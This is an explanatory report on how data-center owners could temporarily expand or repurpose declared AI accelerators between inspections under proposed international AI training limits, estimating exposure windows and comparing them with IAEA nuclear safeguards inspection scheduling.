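# Temporary changes to declared AI data centers between inspections

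## Declared AI data centers and the gap between inspections

Governments that agree to limit the training of advanced AI could check each other's compliance by sending inspectors into data centers. The owner of each site would declare its location, its equipment and what the equipment is for. Inspectors would visit from time to time and compare the site with the declaration. But an owner could change a site after one visit and change it back before the next. No inspection regime of this kind is known to exist for AI, so the discussion of AI below relies on proposals, models and calculations. Nuclear inspectors, however, have worked on a related problem since the 1960s.

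In a hypothetical example of the sequence, inspectors visit a data center twice a year, on dates the owner knows in advance. An accelerator in the table ("chip" for short) is a specialised data-center chip, such as a GPU or TPU, that developers use to train and run large AI models.

| Date | Event | Accelerators on site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Inspectors count the accelerators and find the declared number | 10,000 |
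| 10 March | The first undeclared accelerators arrive | rising |
| 15 April | A training run starts on the extra hardware | 30,000 |
| 20 July | The run ends and the owner stores the finished model | 30,000 |
| 10 August | The last undeclared accelerators leave | 10,000 |
| 1 September | Inspectors return and find the declared number | 10,000 |

Both inspections find nothing undeclared, even though undeclared hardware was in the building for 153 days, from 10 March to 10 August. This period is the exposure window, the only time a visitor could have seen the change. The dates are arbitrary; real ones depend on how fast crews can install accelerators and how long a model takes to train.

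### What an agreement would limit, and what a visit measures

In a training run, many accelerators work together, often for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well on its training data. The run produces a file, which the owner can copy elsewhere afterward. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

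A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which an agreement's rules apply to a training run. The most detailed published draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that the thresholds would need revision because better algorithms make a run of any given size more capable every year.

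A declared facility is a site whose owner has reported its location, equipment and purpose to inspectors. A reversible modification is an undeclared change to a declared facility that the owner undoes before the next expected inspection.

The threshold applies to a total that builds up over time, while an inspector counts chips on a particular day. Suppose N(t) is the number of accelerators on site at time t, and each performs r useful operations per second. The most computation the site can complete between visits at times t₁ and t₂ is then

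C = r × ∫ N(t) dt, taken from t₁ to t₂.

The two counts establish N only at t₁ and t₂. In the example, the 10,000 declared chips provide 1.84 million chip-days over the 184 days between visits, and the 20,000 extra chips add 1.92 million over the 96-day training run. The extra chips more than double the site's total chip-days for the half-year without changing either count.

### What inspectors would compare

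Besides counting chips, inspectors could match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, according to Wasil and colleagues. They could also check the models of chip in use, the site's total computing power and records of large training runs, and look for signs of tampering. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require chips to keep activity logs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a similar scheme, in which states report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifiers of their AI chips to an international organisation and update the report regularly. The scheme would allow chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites, elimination facilities or, for a limited time, in transit.

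Chips need fast links to one another to train a large model efficiently, so an inspector can trace the network's cables and switches to learn which groups of chips could work on the same training run. The floor plan, including power and cooling, shows roughly how much more hardware the building could hold. An empty hall with live power is a reason to inspect the site again, though it is not a violation.

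Serial numbers are better evidence than a count because they expose a swap of one chip for another. They do not reveal a chip that arrived after the first inspection and left before the second, because its number appears on neither list. Activity logs cover the time between inspections, but only for chips that inspectors can examine, and any log stored on a removed chip leaves the building with it.

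The same gap affects compute accounting, a more ambitious method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A data center keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and verifiers check it. The owner then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. This argument depends on a complete list of chips. The accounts would omit every hour worked by the 20,000 extra accelerators in the example and would still balance.

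In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version, inspectors count the chips at a data center and also set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. In the example, undeclared chips are brought in temporarily, which inspectors could miss by monitoring only for removals. If the extra chips come from another declared site, that site is short for five months and an inspector there could notice. If they come from a stock that no one ever declared, every declared site can match its records throughout. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips and their supply chain rather than hunt for secret buildings, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips. That advice also applies to temporary changes, because an owner with no undeclared accelerators can only bring in hardware from other sites.

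### The nuclear precedent: design information verification

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of checking declared sites. Its Statute came into force in 1957, and its staff carried out their first inspection in 1962. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept the agency's safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, so that the agency can verify that none of it goes into weapons. Safeguards include accounts of the material, inspections, seals and surveillance. The agency has traditionally based the frequency of its visits on how long a state would need to turn a given material into bomb components.

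Inspectors also check the facility itself. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines design information verification as the agency's activities at a facility to confirm that the design information the state has provided is correct and complete. That information covers the facility's layout, the form, quantity, location and flow of its nuclear material, and the procedures for accounting for that material. A state must start supplying it as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors first examine the documents, then visit the new facility to confirm that it was built as described, and afterwards return periodically. The agency keeps the right to make these checks until it has verified that the facility is decommissioned.

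The IAEA repeats its visits because it uses the design to decide where to measure material and how to divide the plant into areas for accounting. If the operator later adds a process line or reroutes a flow, instruments that once covered every path may cover only some of them, and even accurate readings could then be misleading. On each return visit, inspectors therefore check both the design information and the inspection plan based on it. The agency also keeps a list of the equipment at each facility that may affect what the plant can do, and states must send an updated design questionnaire when they plan a modification relevant to safeguards.

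In a data-center version, the owner would declare the halls, power supply, cooling, network and accelerators, and inspectors would confirm them when the site opened and again at intervals. The duty to report changes may be the most useful part to borrow. If owners had to give notice before installing accelerators, an unreported installation would itself break the agreement, and inspectors who found one would not have to prove what the chips had computed.

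Still, design information verification is periodic, so it leaves gaps between visits. The IAEA takes seriously the possibility of forbidden work at a declared site, and its glossary includes undeclared reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) at a declared facility among the routes to weapons material. But nuclear inspectors have an advantage because diverted plutonium that was declared is missing afterwards, and the accounts can reveal the loss unless someone falsifies them or makes up the shortfall. Nothing declared is missing after a temporary expansion of a data center, since the extra accelerators have gone back to where they came from and the model is a file that may be in another country.

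### Lasting and temporary expansion

If the owner in the example keeps the extra hardware instead, the inspectors find 30,000 accelerators on 1 September where the declaration lists 10,000. That is 175 days after the first delivery and 43 days after the training run ended, which may well be too late to prevent any harm from the model. Still, if the inspectors see the whole site, a lasting expansion can go undiscovered for no longer than the interval between visits.

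The interval between inspections sets no such limit on a temporary expansion. A visit can detect the expansion only during the exposure window, and even a thorough count afterward cannot detect it. Fixed dates make detection less likely because the owner can schedule the work between them. Extra visits help only to the extent that they make it hard to complete delivery, training and removal without an inspection.

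Wasil and colleagues describe two alternatives to a fixed calendar. Inspectors could be present at certain facilities at all times, as START I, an earlier US-Soviet arms treaty, provided for at some sites. Or a government could demand an inspection at short notice when it suspects a breach, as members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes the stricter course, giving inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, at least at first, and prohibiting any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the monitoring worked as intended, an inspector would see a delivery of 20,000 chips.

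The gap is therefore a problem for weaker agreements, in which inspectors visit only a few times a year, and governments may be more willing to accept such agreements. Wasil and colleagues warn that states may regard on-site inspection as intrusive, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* raises the concern that even basic facts about location and computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Devices built into the chips might one day reduce the need for inspectors on site. The board found no consensus that such devices would work between rival states, and expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

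### Diplomacy and research in late 2026

Researchers are well ahead of governments on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need major investment in new infrastructure. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI.

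The current AI dialogue between the United States and China began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. Both governments confirmed it in September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and it comes with a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios,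 the White House science adviser, who supports dialogue but rejects any "drift toward global governance". That objection would presumably apply to an international inspectorate.

The autumn meetings added little that bears on inspection. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of sharing testing methods and of a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at the meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's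 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Another meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. None of these accounts mentions an agreement between the two governments to cap training runs, declare data centers or admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues wrote in their 2025 draft that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and nothing the two governments have announced since comes close to the draft's terms.

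Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published a paper on this subject, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). They draw on past cooperation between the two countries and examine three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

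Verifying a broad goal requires turning it into a concrete claim that someone can check, and the wording of that claim matters a great deal for temporary changes. Inspectors can settle the claim "This site held 10,000 accelerators on 1 March" in one visit. The claim "This site never held more than 10,000 accelerators between 1 March and 1 September" is much closer to what the other party to an agreement limiting training needs to know, but checking it takes evidence from the days when no inspector was there.

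## How long it takes to install accelerators, train a model and remove them

An owner who expands a site between inspections needs time to bring the accelerators in, train the model and take the accelerators out again. The exposure window, W, is the sum of these periods:

W = installation time + training time + removal time.

The size of the run and the hardware determine the middle term:

training time = H / (n × a × u).

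Here H is the run's total FLOP, n is the number of chips used, and a is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. Utilisation, u, is the share of that peak that goes into useful training over the whole run, including stoppages.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, assuming that each chip peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second and utilisation is 0.4. That peak is roughly the speed of an H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training. The cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and finish in 2.5 million seconds. With 200,000 chips, the run would take about 14.5 days. If crews need 21 days to install the 100,000 chips and 10 days to remove them, the total time W is 21 + 29 + 10 = 60 days.

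All of these inputs are assumptions, and changing them can change the result considerably. Halving utilisation to 0.2 doubles the training time and lengthens the window to 89 days. With 30,000 chips, the number on site in the earlier example of a data center inspected in March and September, the same run takes 96 days. The calculation also assumes that installation, training and removal do not overlap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, believes that with engineering effort developers can add new chips to a run already under way. Training could then begin before the last delivery, which would shorten the window.

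### Installation

The usual benchmark for speed is Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Musk said the project took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, gives the same figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor.

Both companies had an interest in looking fast, and neither figure measures how long it took to install 100,000 accelerators. The 122 days include fitting out the building, which was a dormant industrial site according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. The 19 days end when training began, and NVIDIA does not say how many chips were in place by then, so the first job may have used only a fraction of the cluster.

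xAI's later expansion of Colossus is a better guide to how long it takes to add chips to a working site. According to Data Center Frontier, xAI doubled Colossus to around 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more days, or about 1,100 chips a day. The 60-day example assumes about 4,800 a day, more than four times that pace. If installation took 92 days instead of 21, the window would grow from 60 days to 131. But xAI was still buying chips at the time, and an owner who already had the chips and an equipped hall could probably go faster. Three weeks is therefore an aggressive assumption but not an absurd one, and inspectors planning their visits would rather underestimate the window than overestimate it.

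Manufacturers now do much of the assembly before delivery. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 accelerators in a single rack, which weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kW, according to TechRadar. Lenovo builds and tests its liquid-cooled racks at the factory so that customers can use them immediately. NVIDIA has cut the assembly time for each compute tray from nearly two hours to five minutes in its newer Vera Rubin rack. The full rack takes about two hours to assemble, down from two days, according to Hashrate Index.

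At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,390 racks, which weigh 1,900 tonnes in total. To finish in 21 days, crews would have to place 66 racks a day. Cabling alone does not seem to rule this out. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, an installer's blog post, reports that an experienced two-person crew takes an average of 2.8 hours to install the optical fibre for one rack, using cables with factory-fitted connectors. At that rate, the whole expansion would take about 3,900 crew-hours, or about 20 days for 24 crews working eight hours a day. Plumbing, electrical work and testing would need more people, but a large contractor could still supply enough.

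### Power, cooling and network

Spare power capacity is a tighter limit than labour. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 extra H100s need about 100 MW that the site is not already using. The same number of chips in GB200 racks would draw 167 MW. According to the technical blog manishklach, Vera Rubin racks weigh about 1.8 tonnes and draw 187 to 227 kW each. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw 260 to 315 MW, although an owner would need far fewer of these faster chips for the same training run.

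Few sites have that much idle capacity, and building it is slow. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI took six months to install about 200 MW of cooling at its second Memphis site, and that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to install a comparable amount. This work happens before any undeclared accelerator arrives, so it falls outside the exposure window, but inspectors can still see it. Chillers and transformers take months to install and are much harder for an operator to explain than an empty hall.

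An owner can get around a shortage of power, within limits. Colossus got much of its electricity from portable gas generators on the site, according to Lockwood's website of notes on supercomputers. An owner can also run each chip below its maximum power, which NVIDIA says makes room for up to 30% more GPUs on the same supply. A declared site of 10,000 H100s that added 30% more this way would still need 223 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

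The building also has to suit the hardware. Introl recommends a floor certified for at least 21 kilonewtons per square metre, based on the weight of a loaded rack. The network is another constraint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta connects its largest clusters. Each building has three layers of switches, and a further mesh of links joins the buildings, because a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several. The delay between chips in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack.

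The 60-day example therefore needs spare space, power and cooling across a campus, with switches and fibre already connecting the buildings or ready to install. An expansion of a few thousand chips, by contrast, could fit in one hall. Inspectors who verify a site's design could record its empty rack positions, unused power, spare cooling and free switch ports. Whichever of these runs out first limits how many chips the owner could add without construction work.

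### Early failures and stoppages

Large clusters fail often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, even if each network link ran for five years on average before failing, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. Restarting the job took up to 10 of those minutes, so the cluster was training only 44% of the time. Their method divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs and restarts only the group containing the fault, which raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

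If the 0.4 in the 60-day example described only the hours when the cluster was running, these stoppages would lengthen training from 29 days to 66 at Meta's original rate, and the window from 60 days to 97. With the remedy, training would take 36 days and the window would be 67. Smaller clusters lose much less time to stoppages. A job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time training. Doubling the number of chips therefore cuts training time by slightly less than the half that the formula gives when u is constant.

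New hardware is less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster built from a new type of accelerator with immature software. When the cluster first opened, with more than 1,600 accelerators, it had 5.5 disruptions a day, and the median large job ran for only 2.67 hours before failing. Returning a faulty machine to service took 116 hours, which engineers eventually cut to 12. By July 2025, about three months after they deployed a new management system, a job on 2,048 accelerators could run for more than 79 hours without interruption. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) also mentions high failure rates early in the life of a cluster of thousands of GPUs. That team screened out bad machines before each large run and reached 99% uptime.

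Three weeks for installation leaves little time for such screening. An owner who skipped it would probably lose the time saved later, during training. The problem should be smaller with familiar chips that have already worked in another data center, so where the extra hardware comes from affects the timing as well as the paper trail.

### The length of training runs

Clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators commonly train for weeks or months without a break, according to *MCCL*. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, which frontier runs would reach in about 2027. A developer planning a longer run does better to start later, with faster chips and better algorithms.

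Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 is an example of how much training a developer can now do in a few weeks. Microsoft AI (2026) trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Lockwood infers from the company's figures on lost time that this pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, took 510 hours, or 21 days, on 8,192 GB200 chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter. The model has 35 billion parameters active at a time, so the run comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training.

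Utilisation in Microsoft's run was only about 20%, half of what the 60-day example assumes, but the chips were faster than an H100. The example's utilisation (u) may be too high for current hardware, and its peak speed per chip (a) is certainly too low. Their product is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, close to the roughly 4.2 × 10^14 that each chip delivered over the whole 510 hours.

Other developers have published durations for smaller runs. Arcee AI, an American start-up, rented 2,048 B300 chips for just over 30 days to train its Trinity Large model, and VentureBeat reports that pre-training took 33 days. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days of pre-training and about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP on older A100 chips. The shortest runs, in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), used reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score.

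| Run | Chips | Duration | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1, pre-training | 8,192 GB200 | 21 days | 174,000 |
| SIGMA-MoE | 2,048 of a recent type | 75 days | 154,000 |
| Trinity Large, pre-training | 2,048 B300 | 33 days | 68,000 |
| EngGPT2, pre-training | up to 512 A100 | 23 days | 9,800 |
| Reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model | 256 H100 | 16 to 44 hours | 170 to 470 |

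Pre-training MAI-Base-1 used nearly 18 times as many chip-days as pre-training EngGPT2 but took two fewer days. Developers choose the number of chips to suit their budget and schedule, so the length of a commercial run is a poor guide to how quickly someone could do the same work.

The largest training runs would not fit in the 60-day example. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 310 GWh of electricity. The example's training run uses 100 MW for 29 days, or about 69 GWh. At the same energy per operation, Grok 4 would have needed about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 of the example's chips 129 days, not counting the time to install and remove them.

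It is harder to establish how long a frontier laboratory spends on reinforcement learning. Microsoft's largest job of this kind used 4,096 GPUs to generate the model's attempts and 768 to update the model, according to Lockwood, who gives no duration. The runs of 16 to 44 hours in the table are research experiments on a small fraction of that hardware. Reinforcement learning still matters for the window because it starts from an existing model. An owner who had lawfully pre-trained a model, or obtained one elsewhere, would need the extra chips only for reinforcement learning.

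### Removal

The best-known case of rapid removal involved ordinary servers. In December 2022, Musk chose not to wait for a conventional move out of a Twitter data center in Sacramento, and his team removed more than 700 racks in three days, according to Business Insider. At that rate, removing 1,390 racks would take six days, compared with the ten allowed in the 60-day example.

Racks of accelerators are heavier than ordinary ones and have coolant lines to disconnect, though suppliers have made disconnecting them quick. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* describes hose couplings that a technician can undo with one hand. Moving the racks carefully takes longer. Asia Business Daily's *Moving?* recounts that Musk's movers worked without protective measures and that Twitter's servers were unstable for two months afterwards. An owner who handled the racks roughly would lose expensive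 hardware, but the finished model would be unharmed. Ten days seems a reasonable estimate for removal, which is the least likely of the three stages to determine how long the window lasts.

### Adding chips to empty space

More chips shorten the training but take longer to move. If crews install i chips a day and remove r chips a day, the window in days is

W = n/i + H / (n × a × u × 86,400) + n/r,

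where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. W is smallest when moving the hardware takes exactly as long as training. The 60-day example, with 31 days of moving and 29 of training, is almost at that minimum. At the same daily rates, 200,000 chips would train the model in 14.5 days but take 62 days to move, for a window of about 77 days.

The table below gives this minimum for runs of different sizes, using the same chips and utilisation as in the example. The last column uses the pace of installation xAI achieved when it doubled Colossus, instead of the assumed pace.

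| Run size (FLOP) | Training time on 100,000 chips | Shortest window, assumed pace | Shortest window, Colossus pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 6 days | 11 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 19 days | 34 days |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 60 days | 109 days |
| 10^27 | 289 days | 189 days | 344 days |

Testing and setup take some days regardless of the size of the run, so the figures in the top row are probably too low by a week or more. Even so, an owner with spare capacity could install chips, train a model with 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, and remove the chips within weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes two to four months, and one of 10^27 FLOP takes between six months and a year. Faster chips would shorten all of these times. NVIDIA lists a peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second for its Rubin chip at 16-bit precision, so 25,000 Rubin chips could replace the 100,000 chips in the example and would fill about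 350 racks instead of 1,390.

A strict agreement such as Scher and colleagues' draft would cover the smaller runs, but some research on verification might not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only the use of thousands of chips for multiple months. A run of 10^25 FLOP could fall outside that scope if the owner completed it in a week or two on a larger cluster. A limit on chip-days or FLOP avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how long the run lasts.

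### Swapping declared chips for faster ones

Operators can swap old racks for new ones without spare floor space, because NVIDIA gives successive generations of its current racks the same dimensions. NVIDIA also promises that sites already designed for liquid cooling can install Vera Rubin without changing the cooling system. Newer chips can shorten training, and Arcee told VentureBeat that its 33-day run would have taken two to three months on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

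A site's power supply limits how much computing speed it gains by replacing H100s with newer chips. A site with 10 MW can run about 10,000 H100s. The same supply can power 44 to 53 Vera Rubin racks at 187 to 227 kW each, which hold 3,200 to 3,800 chips. Their combined peak speed at 16-bit precision is only 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the H100s. Developers who can train at 8-bit precision gain much more, because a Rubin chip peaks at 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at that precision. The site's total would then be 5.5 to 6.7 times that of the H100s at 16-bit precision.

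Swapping also doubles the work, because crews must remove the declared chips and install faster ones, then reverse both steps. The site differs from its declaration until the last declared chip is back, so a visitor could notice something wrong for longer than one would expect from W alone. If the faster chips are a new product, the owner should also expect early failures like those Microsoft's researchers encountered.

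At a site of 10,000 chips, an operator could plausibly swap the hardware, train a model and swap the hardware back within weeks if the run used no more than about 10^25 FLOP. Training at that scale would take 19 to 23 days at 16-bit precision and perhaps five days at 8-bit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least six weeks even under the most favourable of these assumptions, plus the time to change the hardware twice. Only a much larger declared site could complete a run of that size in about a month.

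### Reconnecting chips already on site

The quickest change requires no new hardware. An owner who has declared 10,000 chips for answering users' requests could switch them to training through software alone if the chips already share a suitable network. Salpekar and colleagues measured the steps of restarting a training job on about 98,000 GPUs. Obtaining the machines from Meta's internal cloud took up to five minutes, setting up the connections between them took about 200 seconds, and a complete restart took around ten minutes with spare machines standing by. But Meta had built that cluster for training, and a data center designed to serve users may lack the links between racks that a large training run needs.

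Adding those links takes longer. At Introl's rate of 2.8 hours a rack, ten crews could fit new fibre to 139 racks, which hold 10,000 chips, in about 39 working hours. Installing switches, configuring the network and testing it would add more time. So the change itself may take hours if the network already exists, and probably days to weeks if it does not.

After that, only the training time counts. At the speed and utilisation of the 60-day example, 10,000 declared chips complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days and one of 10^25 in 29 days, but need 289 days for 10^26. A declared site of 100,000 chips completes 10^26 in 29 days, half the window needed by an owner who had to install and remove the same number of chips. Inspectors who counted every chip during the run would find exactly the declared number, because no undeclared accelerators are ever present. They would need evidence of what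 the chips were doing, from the cabling, the power draw or the chips' own records.

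## How nuclear safeguards set inspection frequency from conversion time

The IAEA, like anyone planning visits to data centers, has to consider how quickly a violator could act. It uses its estimate of that time to set a target for how soon it should detect a loss of nuclear material, and schedules inspections to meet that target.

The legal basis is the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its two objectives are the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of declared nuclear material from peaceful use, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agreement does not define "timely" or "significant". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) recounts that a group of technical advisers worked on the definitions for several years and submitted numbers in 1977. The advisers described the numbers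 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

### Significant quantity and conversion time

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% of that isotope. These figures allow for material lost in processing, so the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are direct-use materials, so a state could make bomb components from them without further enrichment. Low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, must be enriched further, and its significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

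Conversion time is the time needed to turn a material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the process, and finished the bomb's non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time to transport the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

The times differ because some materials need more processing than others. A state that starts with plutonium metal only has to cast and machine it, while one that starts with plutonium oxide must first reduce the oxide to metal. Irradiated fuel, which has been in a reactor, also needs reprocessing to separate the plutonium. Low-enriched uranium has to go through an enrichment plant.

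| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

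The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition. The 2022 edition has no entry for these goals in its chapter on safeguards concepts, although its chapter on inspections still ties the frequency of visits to them. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the same three figures for the goals.

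### From a timeliness goal to a number of visits

A timeliness detection goal is the IAEA's target for how quickly its inspectors should detect a diversion. In its 2001 glossary, the agency wrote that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time.

Inspectors also have a quantity goal, which concerns the whole period between two full inventories, usually a year. They want to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing in that time, even if someone took it a little at a time. The operator measures or counts everything on site, and the inspectors verify the result and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

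MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory.

MUF should be zero in a store of separate, countable items. It is rarely zero in a plant that processes powders or liquids, because every measurement has some error.

The timeliness goal addresses the sudden removal of a significant quantity. With only a yearly inventory, such a loss could go undiscovered for almost twelve months, so inspectors also carry out interim inspections. They update the accounts from the operator's records and check them against the material present, for example by counting items, examining seals and measuring a sample.

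Suppose a state has two sealed stores. One holds 80 kg of plutonium as oxide, in 80 cans of 1 kg each. The other holds 100 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%. The standard goals give the following schedule.

| | Plutonium store | Low-enriched uranium store |
|---|---|---|
| Material that counts | 80 kg of plutonium | 4,000 kg of uranium-235 |
| Significant quantities | 10 | 53 |
| Timeliness goal | 1 month | 1 year |
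| Full inventory checks per year | 1 | 1 |
| Interim inspections per year | 11 | 0 |
| Total visits per year | 12 | 1 |

The uranium store holds five times as many significant quantities but receives one-twelfth of the visits, because its contents would take much longer to turn into a weapon. In practice, inspectors might come more often, for instance to verify a shipment. But the standard agreement caps routine inspection of a sealed store at 50 person-days a year, and twelve two-day visits by two inspectors would use 48 of them.

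The IAEA also has to decide how thoroughly to check on each visit. Its criteria use detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. If someone had replaced the contents of eight of the 80 plutonium cans, counting the cans would not reveal the loss. Inspectors would have to measure seven randomly chosen cans for a better-than-even chance of finding at least one of the eight, and 20 for a 90% chance.

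A monthly visit therefore does not guarantee detection within a month. If each visit had a 50% chance of finding the loss, the overall chance would pass 90% on the fourth visit. Later visits can still find the loss because the plutonium is still missing.

### How often inspectors have met the goals

The IAEA describes its performance in an annual report to its member states, but little of the detail becomes public. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017), written by a former head of the agency's safeguards department, includes extracts from three of these reports. In 2000, the IAEA evaluated 276 facilities with direct-use material. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of them and the timeliness goal at 85%. The paper also gives results for all facilities by type.

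| Facility type, 2000 | Facilities | Quantity goal fully met | Timeliness goal fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 182 | 86% | 85% |
| Reprocessing plants | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Enrichment plants | 9 | 67% | 89% |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants | 38 | 90% | 100% |
| Other | 119 | 92% | 88% |

These percentages measure whether inspectors did the required work on time. The IAEA counted the timeliness goal as fully met if its staff had completed all the checks its criteria required and resolved any anomalies within the set periods. A missed goal could result from a late visit, and Heinonen stresses that it is not in itself evidence of diversion. Meeting the goal also does not prove that inspectors would have caught a diversion within the target time.

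The record is less detailed after 2000. For 2010, the IAEA reported only whether a facility had met its objectives, without separating quantity from timeliness. In states under integrated safeguards, a streamlined system for countries in which the agency has broader assurance, 93% of the power reactors it evaluated met their objectives, but only 74% of the conversion and fuel fabrication plants did. The 2015 extracts contain no such results.

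Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, is much harsher, writing that the agency rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the resources for many more inspections. However, Roberts gives no success rate, and Heinonen's figures contradict the claim for at least one year. Cochran complains more mildly that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require. This complaint is compatible with a finding that the agency did not fully meet the timeliness goal at 15% of facilities with direct-use material.

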